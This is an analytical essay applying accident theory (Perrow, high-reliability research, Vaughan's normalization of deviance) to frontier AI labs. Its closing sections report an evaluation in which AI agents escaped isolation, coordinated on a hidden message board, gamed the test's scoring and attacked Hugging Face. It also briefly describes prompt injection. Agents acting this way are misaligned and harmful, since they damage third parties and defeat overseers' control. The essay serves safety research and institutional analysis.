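Perrow raised a different objection in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022). He wrote that Vaughan's interpretation minimized the corruption of NASA's safety culture and removed from the case the "extraordinary display of power" that overcame the engineers. He thought much of the evidence in her own book pointed to power, and concluded that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power."

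This argument is persuasive about the final half hour in Utah, but less so about the years before, when engineers and managers agreed. The two explanations also call for different remedies. If shared beliefs were the main problem, NASA needed outsiders to challenge them, but if power was the problem, engineers needed the authority to stop a launch. Vaughan gives more weight to power in her later work. Her Columbia chapter describes how a person's rank determined whether anyone listened, and the board recommended an independent technical authority in an attempt to change who could decide.

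### Why is air traffic control safer?

Vaughan then studied air traffic control, which had a much better record, and published the study as *Dead Reckoning* in 2021. In Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), she said that her earlier books were all about warning signs that people had missed or ignored, whereas air traffic controllers train to notice small anomalies and fix them early. Her 2024 article compared air traffic control directly with NASA.

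She did fieldwork at four facilities in New England: the control towers at Boston's Logan Airport and at Bedford, a radar facility in Boston for aircraft at middle altitudes, and a center in New Hampshire for high-altitude traffic. The first period ran from March 2000 to June 2001. She went back in 2002 because three of the four facilities had handled the planes that hijackers flew into the World Trade Center, and she returned again in the fall of 2017.

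Controllers pass each plane from one section of airspace to the next. If the next controller has no room and refuses the plane, the first controller has to hold it. This causes constant arguments, which controllers must settle quickly because the planes keep moving. The system is officially a hierarchy, but Vaughan says that in practice it is a heterarchy, a term she takes from the sociologist David Stark. In a heterarchy, people at different levels share authority and are expected to disagree openly. Controllers also have a union, and since the 1990s they have had a legal right to take part in designing and introducing new technology.

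Her main example is a merger that went badly. In January 2004, radar controllers from Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a new building with their Boston counterparts. They were used to sitting elbow to elbow in small, dark rooms where they could overhear one another. The new control room was large and bright, the workstations were farther apart, and supervisors sat inside a ring of desks with only three openings, so they could not reach their controllers quickly. Pay also caused resentment because the Manchester controllers received Boston salaries before they could handle Boston's more difficult airspace. The first two to train for it failed.

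Managers, union representatives and controllers from both groups formed a committee to repair the damage. They split the ring of desks into two smaller rings, each with four exits. They divided the airspace into northern and southern areas, with some sectors shared, and tied pay to the difficulty of the work each person could do. Manchester controllers could stay with their old airspace or train for harder work. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs the system, later used the facility as a model for other mergers.

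This shows that people who do the work can fix a bad reform if they have the standing to do so. It is weaker evidence about preventing disasters, because Vaughan's article gives no figures for errors or near collisions before and after the repair. Her comparison with NASA has a larger problem, which is that the two organizations differ in so many ways:

| | Space shuttle | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
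| Technology | Experimental | Standardized |
| Staff | Many specialties, divided between NASA and contractors | Controllers with the same basic job and training |
| When anomalies appear | Mostly after a flight | While planes are moving |
| How people settle disagreements | Test data and several levels of review | Direct negotiation |
| Position of staff | Engineers without a union | Unionized controllers with a legal say in new technology |

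Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences accounts for the safety record. Though NASA was hierarchical, Vaughan says it deliberately put engineers with different specialties in the same group so that they would disagree. During Columbia's flight, engineers at several centers formed their own groups and discussed the foam strike freely, but they could not make managers get the images. Open disagreement seems to help only when the people who disagree can affect the decision.

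Perrow's theory offers a rival explanation. He thought air traffic control had probably started out complex and tightly coupled, and that "better organization" and technical fixes had made it less so. His grid classes airways as having linear interactions and space missions as having complex ones, so he would have expected the shuttle to do worse however it was managed. The two explanations overlap, since heterarchy might be part of the better organization he had in mind. But a controller can hold a plane for a few minutes, which is slack the shuttle's crew did not have after launch.

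Perrow also came to doubt that controllers put safety first. In the 1999 edition he admitted that his own interviews had reflected the assumptions in his questions. He credited the journalist William Langewiesche with finding that controllers judged themselves mainly by how efficiently they used landing slots. If that is right, air traffic control has a culture of production too, and a lack of schedule pressure cannot explain its good record.

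That record has also worsened. In January 2025, ten months after Vaughan's article appeared, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Her description of air traffic control as a system that avoids catastrophe now needs a qualification, although one collision among so many flights does not make it as dangerous as the shuttle.

Many of Vaughan's findings resemble those of the high-reliability researchers, especially on attention to small failures and respect for expertise. But those researchers emphasized how authority shifts under pressure, while Vaughan found conflict and negotiation on ordinary days too. She also pays much more attention to history and to outside forces such as Congress, the airlines and the military. Because she returned after 16 years, she could see a reform damage a safe organization and the staff try to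 restore what they had lost.

Vaughan thinks safety depends on continual repair by experienced people, and that others can take away the means to do it. *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition*, a review of her book, highlights her warning about attempts to save money by replacing controllers with technology and "streamlined" procedures. She thinks each cut makes a collision slightly more likely, even if nothing goes wrong for years.

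## What do AI safety writers take from each tradition when they judge frontier labs?

AI safety writers worry that frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, could also drift toward disaster while nothing visibly goes wrong. They have borrowed ideas from Perrow, the high-reliability researchers and Vaughan, and have often changed what they borrowed.

### Perrow's grid

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), listed organizational failure among four sources of catastrophe and cited Perrow for the view that accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), placed AI on Perrow's grid of complexity and coupling. They thought the AI of the time was complex but loosely coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another.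 They expected later systems to be both complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. They also added two properties, availability and incompleteness. Almost anyone can obtain a model, so failures can start anywhere, and models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar input.

Their forecast about coupling has held up well. Labs now run thousands of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) side by side on shared infrastructure. Their reading of Perrow is less reliable. They illustrate complexity with the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3, but Perrow meant unplanned interactions across a whole plant, including its operators. They also write that Chernobyl unfolded much as he had outlined, although he did not count it as a system accident. They rule out abandoning AI, which leaves only the milder half of his advice. They give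 a good small example of redesign. If a language model helps to control a car, a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation would loosen the coupling.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow more narrowly, to separate risks that follow a simple chain of causes from those in which minor failures interact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone applying his theory to a particular AI deployment to describe the relevant interactions. We learn little from calling a lab complex and tightly coupled unless we know which parts could affect one another and how fast.

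### High reliability as a goal

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued that people and AI systems doing high-risk work should together function as a high-reliability organization. He wanted AI systems to watch for near misses and for overconfidence in the human team, and to have the power to halt operations. He also concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable.

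Dietterich's example was face recognition. Police in South Wales had used it at 15 public events, where it found 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers could cope with that if they had time to check every alarm, but an officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who might be armed would not have time. Dietterich started from the optimistic side of the debate, but his conclusion was close to Perrow's advice to give up some technologies.

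*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Keivan Navaie, 2026) applies the high-reliability traits to research papers. For Navaie, preoccupation with failure means that researchers should keep asking what a safety study might have missed, and reluctance to simplify means that they should record what remains uncertain. Navaie would also have outsiders re-test a share of the most important safety claims, chosen by lottery. In a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment (making AI systems act compatibly with human values), none cited an independent check of its main claim. One person coded the papers, so the result is only a first indication.

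*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that outside auditors assess a lab's safety culture as well as its written policies. It describes a scale from "pathological", where people blame and deny, to high reliability. Rochlin did not want the term "high reliability" to suggest a fixed standard of this kind.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that La Porte's group studied organizations with stable, well-understood technology, whereas frontier labs keep replacing their models and often discover what a new one can do only by testing it. The traits may still help labs, but the good safety records of aircraft carriers are not much evidence that the traits will be enough.

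### Popular versions of Vaughan

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's phrase to AI agents in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published in December 2025. He was especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Companies let agents act on such text, usually nothing bad happens, and people drop their checks because "it worked last time". Rehberger is right that the absence of a successful attack is weak evidence of security, just as safe shuttle flights were weak evidence that the O-rings were safe. He also points out that vendors sell agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their systems. The parallel with NASA is a good one because its engineers had also documented the danger and accepted it.

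The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recommended the essay in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, where he explained deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". Standards did slip at NASA, but Vaughan found that the engineers had followed the protocols. A company whose staff ignore the rules can start enforcing them, but enforcement would have changed little at NASA, where the rules required the analyses that engineers used to justify flying.

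Navaie also cites Vaughan for the claim that well-meant compliance can become box-ticking. But NASA's adversarial reviews were substantive. The random audits Navaie proposes might have caught the outdated paperwork on the second O-ring, but would probably not have overturned the judgment that erosion was tolerable, which the engineers had debated in detail.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on all three traditions in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance). They too blur Vaughan's finding when they write that the hazards behind such disasters were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". NASA's engineers did act on O-ring erosion. They studied it and concluded that the shuttle could fly.

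Their practical advice is more careful. They argue that permission to disagree is not enough, because critics also need protection and real influence over decisions. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or the rest of the group saw it as a formality. Kroll and colleagues point to a practice that large technology companies already use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds the limit, they delay new features. Leaders can override the limit, but doing so has a downside. A lab could bind itself to a safety threshold in the same way. The incentive would be weaker, though, because an outage hurts the company, while an unsafe model may mostly hurt other people.

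### Are labs repeating NASA's history?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They claim that a lab can complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster, because the drift happens through those processes. This is faithful to Vaughan. They identify four mechanisms and trace them through the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

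In AI safety writers' account of Challenger, schedule pressure reversed the burden of proof, and each safe flight made the next approval easier. They use Three Mile Island as an example of structural secrecy. At Boeing, competition with Airbus led the company to modify an old aircraft instead of designing a new one. It added software that could push the nose down, then expanded the software's authority and let it depend on a single sensor. An assessment found each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency's managers overruled concerns raised by its engineers.

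Barkett and colleagues then look for the same mechanisms in frontier labs:

| Mechanism | What they see in labs | Nearest idea in Vaughan |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Labs race one another, the United States races China, and people urging caution have to prove their case | Culture of production |
| False assurance from prior success | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence of safety | Part of the normalization of deviance |
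| Structural secrecy | Safety staff, product teams and leaders work apart, and warnings may not reach those who decide | The same term |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Labs write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies | Not one of her three causes |

Barkett and colleagues take these mechanisms partly from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, so their list need not match Vaughan's. But replacing culture with pressure changes which remedies make sense. They want to insulate safety staff from release schedules, which makes sense if the pressure comes from outside. In Vaughan's account, the engineers shared the concern for cost and schedule, so a separate safety team recruited from the same profession might bring that concern with it.

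"Erosion" is also an odd word for oversight that barely existed before, and Barkett and colleagues call AI governance embryonic. Their comparison with Boeing's self-certification is a reasonable criticism of labs that judge their own models, but it doesn't show that an earlier, stricter system has weakened.

Barkett and colleagues are least convincing on Three Mile Island. They say the operators had long handled small anomalies through informal workarounds, and they present this as a complement to Perrow's theory. But in Perrow's account, the operators were following their training when they cut the emergency water. Barkett and colleagues also apply Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" to the confusing instruments in the control room, which it does not cover. The warning memo that stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox would have been a better example, but they do not mention it.

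According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities, and pilots never learned of important differences in the software. If they are right, the Boeing case looks closer to misconduct than to the honest mistakes Vaughan described.

Barkett and colleagues don't draw on high-reliability research, even though their advice to investigate every odd behavior in a model could have come from it. As a result, they study three disasters and no successes. They accept that their cases show how the mechanisms operate but not how often those mechanisms end in failure. Some organizations with tight schedules and weak outside oversight must have avoided disaster, and studying them would help show which mechanisms matter most.

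### Remedies and limits

Barkett and colleagues want safety teams that can halt a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. Before a release, staff would imagine that it had gone wrong and work out how. Each new generation of models would need its own evidence of safety, and managers would have to answer safety objections in writing. Outside evaluators would get access and funding that do not depend on the labs. An investigative body like the National Transportation Safety Board would publish its findings in full, and staff could report incidents anonymously. Barkett and colleagues also recommend more research into how models work internally, and staged releases that advance only on positive evidence of safety.

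NASA had versions of some of these safeguards, such as contractors' certifications and signed waivers. Written answers to objections can become routine too. The proposed outside investigators and anonymous reports seem stronger, because they would take information out of the organization before its own reviewers had decided what it meant.

Barkett and colleagues admit they can show only that conditions in labs are consistent with the normalization of deviance. The full record of such a drift exists only after a disaster. Engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether strange behavior in a model counts as an anomaly. They also acknowledge that AI developers think and write far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did, and that their own argument partly conflates companies with governments.

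They suggest that future research compare the testimony of people who left OpenAI, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. Agreement among them would be useful to know about, but people who resign over safety are likely to think standards have slipped. A study that left out the employees who stayed would repeat the mistake of the Presidential Commission, which called only the engineers who had opposed the launch.

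### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, without many of the protections that OpenAI's released products have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

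OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. Security staff rebuilt it and testing resumed, although the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

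Scholars in the three traditions would focus on different parts of this story. The comparison below is an inference from their theories, not a published analysis by Perrow, Vaughan or the high-reliability researchers.

Perrow's theory highlights the service that the agents shared to install software. OpenAI had given each agent its own isolated computer, but one weakness in the shared service could defeat many barriers at once. The impossible tasks, the missing protections and training that had sometimes rewarded cheating made matters worse. The incident looks more like a system accident than Challenger does. It is harder to judge how tightly coupled the system was, because more than 50 agents found the new message board within hours, while staff had about six weeks between the first signs and the break-in. Sagan might add that the test was itself a safety measure. Perrow's approach would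 favor removing shared services, adding slack, and giving up tests that nobody can contain.

A high-reliability researcher would ask why the first stray messages did not make people doubt the isolation as a whole. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. High-reliability researchers would probably approve, because someone who suspects danger no longer has to prove it before stopping work.

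Vaughan would start with what the staff believed at the time. The gap between the team that saw the messages in May and the leaders who responded in July looks like structural secrecy, since OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that anyone hid anything. Normalization is harder to establish. Researchers had known for years that models find unintended ways to score well, so staff may have treated the new behavior as another familiar case, as NASA did with foam. To judge that, we would need to know why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27 and whether deadlines affected them.

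METR cannot settle this, because its work did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. Its three investigators spent six days at the company and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did, with heavy help from AI. A study like Vaughan's would need interviews with OpenAI's staff and the messages they wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

It also matters whether OpenAI followed its own rules. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports the view that the models may have become dangerous enough that company policy required a temporary pause in development. If OpenAI knew this and carried on, the term "normalization of deviance" would understate what it did wrong.

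### Learning or normalization?

Labs publish policies that set out which dangers would make them hold back a model, and they occasionally revise them. Barkett and colleagues propose using these revisions as a test that doesn't require waiting for a disaster. They treat revisions that follow new safety evidence as a sign of learning, and those that follow competitors' moves as a sign of normalization. If normalization is happening, they also expect the wording to become more permissive and the clauses that allow for competition to become more entrenched.

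OpenAI's new rules after the break-in would count as learning, but this is a weak test, since NASA also tightened its procedures after Challenger. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a more revealing case. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. Its critics say it is giving in to the race it warns about. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the dropped commitments.

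The change does not resemble what Vaughan found at NASA, although it appears to meet the test for normalization because Anthropic gave competition as a reason and the new terms are more permissive. The NASA engineers did not think they were lowering a standard, whereas Anthropic knowingly gave up a commitment and defended the decision in public. The test does not cover a strategic choice like this, whether or not it was a good one. Competitors' behavior can also be relevant to safety. If a pause by one lab really would give the lead to less careful ones, a policy that ignored this would be worse.

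Timing alone could also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rival labs release major models at random, one every two weeks on average. A lab that revised its policy without considering its rivals would still have a 1 − e^−2, or 86%, chance of doing so within four weeks after a release. The test would work better if labs stated in advance what evidence would justify loosening a commitment, so outsiders could check whether that evidence had emerged.
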